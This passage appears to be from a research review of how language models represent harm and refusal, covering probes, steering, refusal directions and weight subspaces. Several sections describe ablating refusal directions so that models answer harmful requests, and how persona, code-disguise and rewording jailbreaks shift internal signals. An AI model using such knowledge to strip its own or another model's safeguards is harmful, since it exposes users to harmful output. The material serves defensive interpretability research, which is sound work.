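The probes in the previous section treated harm as a single category. A direction fitted to fraud, weapons and racial hatred together could reflect something the model represents the same way for all three. It could also be an average of separate directions that happens to work well enough on each. A probe is likely to catch a kind of harm missing from its training data only in the first case.

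Researchers have tested whether all harms share one direction by fitting a direction for each kind of harm and measuring how similar these directions are. They are quite similar, though part of the similarity comes from the harmless prompts used for comparison.

### Fifty-five probes on one model

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate linear probe to Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, data theft and weapons. They trained each probe to distinguish ten prompts about its kind of harm from ten harmless Alpaca prompts, using the output of each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, at every token of a prompt.

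Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data from the same sources. This figure is less reliable than it looks because each probe had only 20 prompts and kept a tenth of its data for testing. If the data was split by prompt, the test set was two prompts. If it was split by token, the test and training tokens came from the same sentences.

In a harder test, Shah and colleagues used 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school maths problems, and flagged a prompt if any of the 55 probes did. Average accuracy across layers fell to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the early and late layers, most of the errors were harmful requests that passed as safe, even though one probe was enough to flag a request and maths problems look nothing like requests for harm. Badly placed thresholds may explain some of the drop, since Llorente-Saguer measured an average AUROC of 0.96 on HarmBench requests, and AUROC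 doesn't depend on a threshold.

To see how far the probes agree, Shah and colleagues computed the effective rank of their weight vectors. Place the 55 vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix. The square of its first singular value, σ₁², is the sum of the vectors' squared projections onto the single direction that fits them best. The next square, σ₂², is the same sum for the best direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. Together the squares add up to the total squared length of all the vectors. The effective rank K is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share τ of this total:

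K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ.

Suppose the singular values are 9, 2 and 1. Their squares are 81, 4 and 1, which add up to 86. The first direction accounts for 94.2% of the total and the first two for 98.8%. The effective rank is therefore 2 at τ = 0.95 but 1 at τ = 0.90.

For the 55 probes, the effective rank at τ = 0.95 was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If all the vectors have the same length and every pair has the same cosine c, the best direction accounts for (1 + 54c)/55 of the total. Reaching 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95, so by this measure even the probes for employment scams and weapons are almost the same, at about 18° apart.

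### What the shared harmless prompts contribute

All 55 probes used the same ten Alpaca prompts as their harmless examples, which makes the probes more alike whatever the model represents. We can treat each probe as a difference in means, d = a − b, where a is the average activation for one kind of harm and b is the average for the ten harmless prompts. The same b is then subtracted in all 55 probes. A standard probe that starts from zero weights and sees equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples moves in exactly the direction d on its first training step.

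Suppose three kinds of harm have averages (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1). If the harmless average is (0, 0), the differences from it are the same three vectors. Their squared singular values are 300 and 2, so one direction accounts for 99.3% of the total and the effective rank is 1. If a different set of harmless prompts has average (9, 0), the differences become (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). The squared singular values are then 3 and 2, and the effective rank is 2, even though the harm averages are unchanged.

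The shared baseline can produce one dominant direction by itself, even if the kinds of harm are completely unrelated. Suppose the averages for the 55 kinds and the harmless average are all perpendicular and equally long. Any two differences then have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −b. One direction accounts for 51% of the total, and each of the other 54 for less than 1%.

A figure of 95% rather than 51% requires that the harmful prompts also share something the Alpaca prompts lack. The distance from the harmless average to the average over all harms must be more than four times the distance from that overall average to the average for a typical kind of harm. The shared factor could be harm, but it could also be sentence form, length or subject matter.

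Shah and colleagues ran the probes on toxic and non-toxic sentence openings and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several kinds of harm. The lists for weapons (at layer 16) and data theft (at layer 19) share nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". The remaining word is "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware" for data theft. This overlap is what we would expect from a large shared component and a small specific one, but the shared component looks more like a detector of news reports than of harm.

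A simple control would resolve most of this uncertainty. Researchers could write ten prompts on each of 55 harmless topics, such as gardening, chess and train travel, in the same style as the harmful prompts, and fit a probe for each topic against the same Alpaca prompts. If the effective rank is again 1, the original result is not evidence about harm. Giving each kind of harm its own closely matched harmless prompts would be even better, because the probes would no longer share a baseline.

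### Why a second set of probes works

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe for the same kind of harm. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. This seems to contradict Llorente-Saguer, who found that removing a direction and refitting left detection near chance in two of four models.

The two experiments removed different directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means, which makes the harmful and harmless averages identical. Shah and colleagues removed the direction of a trained probe's weights, which generally differs from the difference in means. If the angle between the two directions is θ, removing the probe's direction leaves sin θ of the original gap between the averages, or half of it at 30°. For example, if harmful requests average (1, 1), harmless ones average (0, 0) and the trained probe is (1, 0),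 removing the probe's direction leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so that coordinate still separates the groups as well as before.

With so few prompts and thousands of dimensions, a second probe could also easily fit accidental features of the same sentences. The second probe is linear too, so its high accuracy does not seem to be evidence for the nonlinear representation that Shah and colleagues suggest. If the accuracy does not come from accidental features, it shows that harmful and harmless prompts differ along more than one direction.

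The probes in the second set were also similar to one another, with an effective rank of 1 in every layer once τ was lowered to 0.84. So at least two roughly perpendicular directions work across all 55 kinds of harm. The original effective rank couldn't have shown this, because it included only one vector per kind. An effective rank of 1 means that the 55 probes are similar, but harm could still take up more than one dimension of the model's activations.

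Interventions gave mixed results. In Llama, removing the common direction raised the share of safe responses to JailbreakBench requests from 89% to 91%, a difference of two requests. Subtracting a multiple of the direction while keeping each activation's length constant made every response safe at the best setting. The same technique cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request until the model complies, from 94% to 50%, but in Qwen2-7B the attack still succeeded every time. Without a comparison against random directions, it is hard to know how much of the improvement in Llama depends on the direction's connection to harm.

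### Seven kinds of harm during training

Much better data on individual kinds come from OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developer has released copies saved throughout training. In 39 of these copies, researchers tracked seven kinds of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each kind, they took 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a large set of harmful questions and answers sorted by category, and computed the difference in means between these and 1,000 Alpaca prompts. They used the same middle layer throughout, which was sensible because *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* found that the direction for even one kind of harm rotates substantially between early and late layers.

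The seven directions always remained distinct. Those for drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy violation was the furthest. The researchers describe the space as shared but structured.

The structured part of this finding is more secure than the shared part. These directions also share an Alpaca baseline, so the same objection applies to their similarity. But the baseline cancels when one direction is subtracted from another, since (a₁ − b) − (a₂ − b) = a₁ − a₂. The researchers also compared each kind with a general harm direction, computed from a balanced mix of all seven. Some of that similarity is automatic, because the mix includes every kind. Even seven perpendicular directions of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.38 with their average.

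A space can have an effective rank of 1 and still be structured. At a 95% threshold, up to 5% of the probes' squared length can lie off the common direction, so a typical probe could still have a component of its own about 22% (√0.05) as long as the whole vector.

Whether the structure reflects meaning is less clear, because some of it was present before training began. A network with random weights has no concept of privacy or violence, but it gives different words different activations, so two categories with similar vocabulary get similar directions. The relationships between the kinds of harm changed most in the first 100,000 training steps and only slightly after that. When the developer began training the model to follow instructions, all the directions shifted sharply, and those for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general direction.

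Detection scores had the same problem, with AUROC close to its maximum even in the untrained network. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. This lowered the scores for some kinds of harm in early copies of the network from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum.

The most convincing test paired harmful requests with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. Probes on the untrained network scored close to chance, and scores rose during training. When the harmless versions also had different phrasing, scores were again high early in training, so sentence structure alone can account for much of a probe's score. A harm probe that scores 0.95 on ordinary test data could be detecting little more than sentence structure. The rise on the matched pairs is better evidence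 that the model learns something about harm itself.

Steering supports this to some extent. The researchers added the directions to the finished model while it responded to a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, it refused 31% of them. Directions from the earliest copies did not control refusal reliably, even after rescaling. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest effects, and those from after instruction training had large effects, sometimes making the model refuse nearly every question. Subtracting the directions lowered refusals only a little.

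These effects are hard to reconcile with the Llama experiments. In OLMo, adding harm caused refusals, which makes sense if the model refuses because it detects harm. Removing the harm direction made Mohammad and Bayazıt's models refuse less, which also fits. But Shah and colleagues subtracted harm and got safer responses. Their intervention may have obscured the harmful subject, so that the model answered a milder question and an automatic judge counted the answer as safe. They also intervened on attention outputs, whereas the OLMo researchers used the residual stream. When Shah and colleagues repeated their experiment on the residual stream, safety did not consistently improve.

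Harm can also be divided by what the model does in response. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels individual sentences in models' written reasoning with categories such as rationalising a harmful request or carrying it out, and reports that these categories correspond to distinct directions in four models. A monitor might therefore need separate directions for stages of misbehaviour as well as for topics.

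### Harm and moral wrongness

If kinds of harm are branches of a general concept of harm, that concept might be a branch of something broader, such as moral wrongness. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared harm with moral wrongness. Its main moral subspace is the span of three directions, each the difference in mean activations between morally loaded and neutral texts from one dataset. In one pair, the morally loaded text describes a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and the neutral text describes a driver who slows down for a cyclist. The harm direction comes from pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, such as how to embezzle from an employer and how to handle an employer's funds honestly.

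In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, the part of the harm direction inside the moral subspace was 0.18 of the direction's length, and in several smaller reasoning models it was 0.11. A random direction would give about 0.04. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that about 85% of the harm direction lies outside the moral subspace.

That percentage seems to come from subtracting lengths from 1, but the squares of perpendicular lengths add up to 1, not the lengths themselves. For GPT-OSS, the inside length of 0.18 has a square of 0.03, so about 97% of the squared length is outside, which is more than 85%. The study also reports an overlap of 0.46 for OLMo-3. If this is a length as well, about 79% is outside, which is less than 85%.

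A small overlap is also less surprising because the two measurements use different tokens and different kinds of text. The moral directions come from an average over all the tokens of a text, usually a story or statement, while the harm direction comes from a single token position in a request. Llorente-Saguer found two harm directions by reading different tokens, and even those overlapped only slightly. A fair comparison would use the same tokens and the same kind of text for both.

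The causal evidence is mixed. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's moral judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama experiment with vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed no judgements and pushed replies towards "safe". The claim that harm affects moral judgement therefore depends on the Qwen result. The second Llama result is also a good reason to be cautious about steering results that lack such a control, including those of Shah and colleagues.

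Another experiment on OLMo-3 copied activations between 42 pairs of matched requests, but only within part of the moral subspace. It measured what fraction of the full effect each partial copy reproduced on two internal scores, one for moral judgement and one for refusal. Widening the copy from one moral direction to 16 raised the fraction for judgement from 0.05 to 0.66. The fraction for refusal levelled off at about 0.24, close to the 0.33 from copying the harm direction alone.

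This suggests that OLMo-3's refusals depend mostly on harm, while its judgements depend on broader moral content. The evidence is tentative because the confidence interval for the main contrast between the two scores includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral content affected refusal (0.85) about as much as judgement (0.79), and harm alone gave 0.59. Harm may be a fairly separate concept in some models and part of a broader moral concept in others.

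In the same study, averaging each moral dataset into one direction gave an effective rank of 3. When Reblitz-Richardson instead pooled the differences between individual pairs of texts, it took 385 dimensions to cover 90% of the variance. Averaging removes what varies from text to text, so the averages can have a low rank even when the texts themselves have a very high one. The 55 harm probes also summarize many tokens, so their rank of 1 has the same limitation.

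### The search for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that safety has no linear subspace of its own in five Llama and Qwen models. This seems incompatible with any harm direction, but most of their tests were on weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than activations.

They first subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the leading singular directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then trained the safe model further, either on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change inside the candidate subspace. A real safety subspace should contain a larger share of the harmful change than of the maths change, but the candidate contained about the same share of each.

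The candidate subspace made both kinds of training more effective than a random subspace of the same size. With a quarter of the directions kept, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.53 on maths, compared with 0.50 for a random subspace. After training on harmful answers, its harmfulness was 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.65 for a random subspace. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on the model.

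In another experiment, a fifth of the new training data was harmful and the rest was maths. Removing the candidate directions from the resulting weight change made the model less harmful but also worse at maths.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the leading directions of different weight changes overlap. Perpendicular subspaces score 0 and identical ones score 1. The floor and a wall of a room score 0.5, because they share one direction out of two. For ordinary safety-trained models, the largest overlap was between the weight changes from harmful training and those from maths training. If safety had its own subspace, the largest overlap should have been between safety training and harmful training, since both change how safe the model is.

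Only the last main test used activations. The researchers ran 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections through the models, found the leading directions for each set, and computed the same overlap. The two harmful sets were not consistently more similar to each other than to the maths prompts. The researchers conclude from these results that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

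The activation test can't support that conclusion, because two sets of points can share their leading directions and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmless and harmful prompts both vary between −10 and 10 along x, but harmless prompts have y = 0 and harmful prompts have y = 1. Nearly all the variation in both sets is along x, so the overlap is 1, yet the threshold y > 0.5 separates them perfectly. Real activations seem to resemble this example, since Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction was about 82° from the direction in which harmless activations vary most.

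In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues make a narrower claim. They accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a given model, but deny that these form a stable subspace that encodes only safety and stays valid through further training. Their weight experiments support this quite well, at least for the subspaces they tried. The claim matters to developers who hope to preserve a model's safety by shielding a few directions from later training, but it has little bearing on whether a probe can detect harm.

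In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a separable component in the weights by looking for individual weights instead of leading directions. They estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers, then set to zero the weights that mattered for those answers but not for ordinary tasks. These made up at most 0.001% of all weights, or about 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The models became much less able to give harmful answers, even under attacks that normally defeat their safeguards, and kept most of their other abilities.

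The weights were also largely shared across kinds of harm. Removing those identified from malware answers also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded prompts that combined the two kinds of harm being tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, the weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while the weights for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

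This is better evidence than the 55 probes provide that all harms have something in common, because it comes from changing the model and doesn't depend on a handful of Alpaca prompts. But it concerns how models produce harmful answers. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, so recognition must rely at least partly on other weights. Even if all harmful answers depend on a shared mechanism, that doesn't show that models use one direction to recognise every kind of harm.

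### Whether a general direction with remainders is a hierarchy

These studies make it plausible that each kind of harm has a direction made up of a general part and a smaller part of its own. A hierarchy would also need levels between general harm and the individual kinds, so that poisoning and shooting, for example, share something that phishing lacks. The split into general and specific parts is not enough to show a hierarchy, because any set of vectors, including 55 random ones, can be written as an average plus remainders.

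Suppose the directions for poisoning, shooting and phishing are h + v + p, h + v + s and h + e + f. Here h is common to all harms, v to all violence and e to all deception, while p, s and f are each specific to one harm. Suppose also that these parts are perpendicular and have length 1. The squared distance between poisoning and shooting is then 2, since only p and s differ. Between poisoning and phishing it is 4, since v, p, e and f all differ. These distances match the number of steps between the same harms in the tree from the first section. Without the middle level, v and e disappear and every pair is at a squared distance of 2. With or without that level, h cancels when one direction is subtracted from another, so its size doesn't affect whether there is a hierarchy.

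Shah and colleagues came close to testing this. They clustered the 55 probes by similarity and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. So the probes show no sign of the expected tree, but this is weak evidence against a hierarchy because, with ten prompts per kind, the small differences between probes could be mostly noise.

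The OLMo directions do form groups, but probably not the ones a person would choose. For example, the direction for violence is close to the one for financial crime. This clustering was partly present before training. Similarly, Reblitz-Richardson reports that directions for different moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, were positively related but did not fall into the two clusters that a well-known psychological theory predicts.

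A proper test would need hundreds of prompts per kind, written in a uniform style. Researchers should first fit each kind's direction twice, on separate halves of its prompts, and check that the two remainders agree. If they don't, the remainders are too unreliable to arrange in a tree. If they do, researchers could then test whether kinds with the same parent are closer together than kinds with different parents, and whether the difference is larger than with shuffled parent labels. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the grouping comes from vocabulary.

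Even a clear result would show only that related harms are near each other, which can also be true of representations with no hierarchy. To find out whether the model represents violence as its own category, one could train a probe on prompts about poisoning and arson and test it on prompts about shooting. If it does, this probe should do better than one trained on the same number of prompts about fraud and harassment, and about as well as one trained on shooting itself.

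## What steering shows about harmfulness and refusal

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so researchers also change the model's activations while it runs and check whether its answers change. The most informative of these experiments suggests that judging a request harmful and refusing it are partly separate processes, controlled by different directions. Most other steering results are only about refusal, because the researchers counted refusals without testing whether the model's judgement of the request had changed.

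### What makes an intervention convincing

Any large enough change to a model's activations alters its output, so researchers need to compare their chosen vector with a random one of the same length. Kompella and Mahajan (2026) did this in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* with Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Adding a harm direction made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, while adding a random vector made it refuse about 13%, so perhaps a fifth of the effect had nothing to do with harm.

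A random vector is a fairly lenient control. Activations vary mainly along a small share of directions, and a random vector mostly lies outside these, so adding it may affect the model's output less than adding any vector computed from real text. The difference between activations on requests about cooking and on requests about sport would be a stricter control.

Researchers also need to check that the steered model still writes sensible text and answers harmless requests. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found that Gemma-2-9B stayed coherent at every strength they tried at layer 20, up to twice the natural size of the signal. At layer 31, steering at one and a half times the natural size made every answer incoherent. A judge that only counts harmful answers would rate this text as safe. Steering with Kompella and Mahajan's harm direction made the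 model refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

Most of the interventions below add or remove a direction, but an intervention can also move an activation back into a fitted safe region or along a curve.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that one direction governs whether chat models refuse. To find it, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at a chat-template token after the instruction. Adding this vector made models decline harmless requests, and ablating it made them stop declining harmful ones. Ablation sets every request's component along the direction to zero, so the model can no longer use that component to tell requests apart.

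The direction affects more than refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found that ablating it lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8.

These experiments also leave it unclear whether the direction represents refusal, harm or both. Suppose harm adds (1, 0) to an activation and the decision to refuse adds (0, 1). A well-behaved model refuses harmful requests, which lie at (1, 1), and answers harmless ones, which lie at (0, 0). The difference in means is (1, 1), so adding it to a harmless request adds harm and refusal equally. To separate them, a researcher needs cases where the model mistakenly answers harmful requests, at (1, 0), and refuses harmless ones, at (0, 1). Wollschläger and colleagues call this vector the harmfulness direction in one passage and the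 refusal direction elsewhere.

One reason to think harmfulness and refusal differ is that they seem to emerge at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction in OLMo-3 and the corresponding direction in its base model, and the cosine between them was only 0.155. Unrelated directions with the same pattern of variance rarely exceed 0.07, so the base model has at most a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Yet Llorente-Saguer's harm probes worked almost as well on base models, so most of the harm signal seems to predate the refusal direction. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgements, which scored 0.73 and 0.75 in the two conditions.

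### A test that separates harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes as the example requires. They examined the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template text that follows it. The model has processed the whole instruction by the time it reaches either token, so either could carry information about all of it.

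The researchers located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it mistakenly refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, the requests instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse them.

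Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse, so the refusal rate alone could not show that the directions do different things.

They therefore added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and words of refusal, because recognising harm now requires an affirmative answer.

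| Request | Answer without steering | After changing harm | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (harm added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (harm subtracted) | No |

The results for the harm direction are more convincing. Adding this direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" to the appended question. A change in the model's estimate of how harmful the request is explains both effects. A general push towards negative words would explain only the refusal, and a push towards affirmative words would explain only the "Certainly".

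The cake result is weak evidence about the refusal direction. The model was already answering "No", and making refusal words more likely would also produce "No", so the result can't show that the model's judgement stayed the same. The bomb result is more useful because the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No", whereas it should have stayed "Certainly" if adding the refusal direction had made the request seem more harmful. The direction therefore seems to promote refusal words even when they are the wrong answer to a question about harm.

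This is direct evidence that a harm direction affects a model's judgement of harm, but it doesn't show that only one direction does. The result also needs replication in more models, because a similar effect on moral judgements in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment with a random control.

Separate harm and refusal signals would help explain some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed high for some of them. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses the harm signal. It was 75% accurate on persuasive jailbreaks that succeeded against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This advantage is specific to such jailbreaks, since Llama Guard 3 did much better in Llorente-Saguer's broader test.

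### Where the two directions diverge

The angle between the harm and refusal directions seems to depend on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token used. The cosine similarity between the directions peaked around layer 12, where they were closely aligned, and fell in the later layers until they were nearly perpendicular.

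Kompella and Mahajan found no such coupling in Sarvam-30B. The cosine between the harm and refusal directions was at most 0.10 at every layer when they combined six languages, and at most 0.15 in any single language at layer 11. The two studies probably disagree because they define refusal differently. Chua and colleagues' refusal direction is a difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so it includes any harm signal still present at the later token. Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's refusals with its compliant answers at the point where it gives its verdict, which comes closer to isolating refusal. However, the models also differ, and Sarvam-30B reasons in writing before it answers.

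Sarvam-30B also provides good evidence that languages can share a harm direction. At layer 11, the directions for five Indian languages had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. The researchers compared each harmful prompt with a matched harmless one, so a shared baseline is a less likely explanation for the similarity than it was for the 55 probes. The result may not apply to other multilingual models, because Sarvam-30B writes most of its reasoning in English script even when the request is in another language.

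Although the harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular in this model, adding the harm direction caused refusals. The effect was largest at early layers. When Kompella and Mahajan added the direction at layer 8, the model refused 93% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with only 29% at layer 14. These percentages are rough, since adding the direction at layer 10 with the same strength produced a refusal rate of 65% in the main experiment and 80% in the comparison of layers.

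A single push raised the probability of refusing words at layer 10, but the effect faded within a few layers and was gone by the output, so the researchers had to repeat the push at every token the model generated. Adding the refusal direction caused refusal in at most one of five trials. Five trials are very few, but the result suggests that a direction can track refusal closely without being a good way to cause it.

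Chua and colleagues also measured harm and refusal directions while the model was answering. To find the refusal direction, they compared refusing continuations with harmful ones, so that differences between prompts would largely cancel. At layer 27, the harm direction from the prompt aligned with the one from the answer, and the two refusal directions also aligned with each other. The harm and refusal directions remained nearly perpendicular. This makes it less likely that they differ only because they were measured at different tokens.

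Three types of jailbreak affected the harm and refusal signals differently. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low. Prompts disguised as code lowered both. Prompts that reworded the request lowered the harm signal but activated the refusal signal, and the model still complied. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction determines whether the model refuses, at least at layer 27. For the persona and reworded prompts, both signals became strong once the model was writing its harmful answer.

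These signals suggested a defence. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests would activate harm and refusal together. If p and q are the cosines of the activations with the two directions and m is a target, the penalty for a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q).

With m = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. The training also includes a similar penalty during the answer. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Because the same training also rewards the model for writing refusals, these drops are only weak evidence that the link between the two directions caused them.

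### How much an angle can show

Small cosines between the harm and refusal directions suggest that the two concepts are separate, but the strength of this evidence depends on the token where the cosines are measured. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations just before the model answers effectively vary in only 8 to 15 dimensions. In 15 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.26 in absolute value, far larger than in the full activation space.

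Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.10 between refusal and moral judgement at this token in OLMo-3, and interprets it as active separation. But about three in ten pairs of random directions in 15 dimensions would have a cosine at least that close to zero, so the measurement doesn't show that training pushed the two directions apart, although it is consistent with separate decisions.

Even an exact angle may be weak evidence of whether two features are separate. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes the vector that stores a feature from the vector that a linear probe uses to read it. A layer stores features by adding up their storage vectors, each multiplied by the feature's value. The paper proves that a layer can accurately store and read many features if few are active at once, even when each feature's two vectors are almost perpendicular.

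The proof gives every storage vector a large component in common and every reading vector a different one. A small version with two features needs four dimensions:

- Feature 1 has storage vector a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and reading vector b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3).
- Feature 2 has storage vector a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0) and reading vector b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3).

If the features have values 2 and 5, the activation is 2a₁ + 5a₂ = (2, 5, 21, 0). Its dot product with b₁ is 2 and with b₂ is 5, so both readings are exact. But a₁ and b₁ look unrelated, with a cosine of 1/10 (an angle of 84°), even though they store and read the same feature. The storage vectors a₁ and a₂ look nearly the same, with a cosine of 9/10 (26°), although their features are independent.

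The effect of steering depends on which vector a researcher adds. Adding a₁ raises the first reading by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding b₁ raises the first by 10 and the second by 9, so b₁ is a very imprecise steering vector even though it is a perfect probe. Ablation can also overshoot. Removing everything along a₁ changes the activation to (−4.5, 5, 1.5, 0), which takes the first reading to −4.5 instead of zero, because feature 2 shares most of its storage direction with feature 1.

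The effect depends on long vectors. If no storage or reading vector is longer than γ and the readings are within ε of the true values, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the example, γ² is 10 and ε is zero, so the smallest possible cosine is 1/10. When all the vectors have length 1 and the readings are exact, each feature's two vectors must be identical. We can't assume that language models use an arrangement as extreme as the example, but it is a reason not to conclude from an angle alone that harm and refusal are separate in late layers or merged at layer 12. The test with the added question is better evidence because it measures what each direction does.

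### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether refusal has only one direction. They used an optimisation method to look for vectors with two properties: adding more of the vector makes refusal more likely, and ablating it stops refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged. They then looked for whole cones of such vectors. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors b₁ to bₙ contains every combination

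λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ negative and at least one positive.

With basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −1), because a negative amount of a basis vector could weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports refusal cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. In tests of 256 vectors from each cone, the weakest vectors became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance deteriorated beyond four dimensions. Five is therefore better read as the limit of what the search found than as a measurement of how many dimensions refusal has.

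A cone of vectors that cause refusal when added would exist even if a model had just one refusal direction. Suppose the model refuses whenever w·h is high enough, where h is the model's activation and w is the refusal direction. Adding any vector with a positive projection onto w then makes refusal more likely, and half of all directions have a positive projection onto w.

Ablation is a stricter test. If an activation lies along w, ablating a direction at angle θ to w removes a share cos²θ of the signal. For perpendicular directions, these shares add up to at most 1, so five such directions each remove at most 20% on average. In this simple case, a single direction can't explain a five-dimensional cone unless removing that little of the signal is enough to stop a refusal. This is only a rough guide, because real activations have other components and pass through many layers.

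Perpendicular directions can also affect one another in later layers. For example, a layer that adds 1.5 times the first coordinate to the second turns the activation (2, 1) into (2, 4). If a researcher ablates the first coordinate before this layer, the layer receives (0, 1) and returns it unchanged. The second coordinate is then 1 instead of 4, although the researcher removed only something perpendicular to it. Wollschläger and colleagues found a new refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

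They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer examined. They found several refusal directions that roughly met this criterion. Each affected refusal more than random vectors did, though the effect shrank as they searched for more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one.

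This is good evidence against a single refusal direction. It is weaker evidence for entirely separate mechanisms, because two directions can leave each other unchanged and still influence the same later decision. The researchers also acknowledge that optimising all the directions for the same target answers may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

None of these experiments measured judgements of harm. A refusal cone might contain a harm direction, since Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harm direction also causes refusals. Asking the model their added question while steering with each of the cone's basis vectors would show which vectors change its judgement of harm and which only make refusing words more likely.

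### Failed searches for toxicity and sentiment

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tried to extend the cone method to toxic content but failed. They looked for a toxicity direction using ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 toxic and harmless phrases about minority groups. Ablating the difference in means stopped the model from refusing outright, but it still did not produce toxic text. Ablating a second direction, based on differences between the activations of two models, made the output unintelligible. Without a valid direction to start from, they couldn't train a cone.

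The failure is weak evidence about how models represent toxicity. Unintelligible output means the intervention damaged the model, and results from a damaged model can't establish whether a concept has a direction. The first attempt is also ambiguous because the ablation may have removed a particular way of wording refusals while leaving other mechanisms that prevent abusive output. Both attempts concern producing toxic text, and a model could recognise toxicity along a clear direction but need much more than that direction to write it.

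The search method also misses some cones. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment, although earlier researchers had reported a sentiment direction. They did find cones for true and false statements, but in Qwen2.5-3B the two-dimensional cone changed 45% of answers and the four-dimensional one 79%. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, so the search probably missed a better two-dimensional cone.

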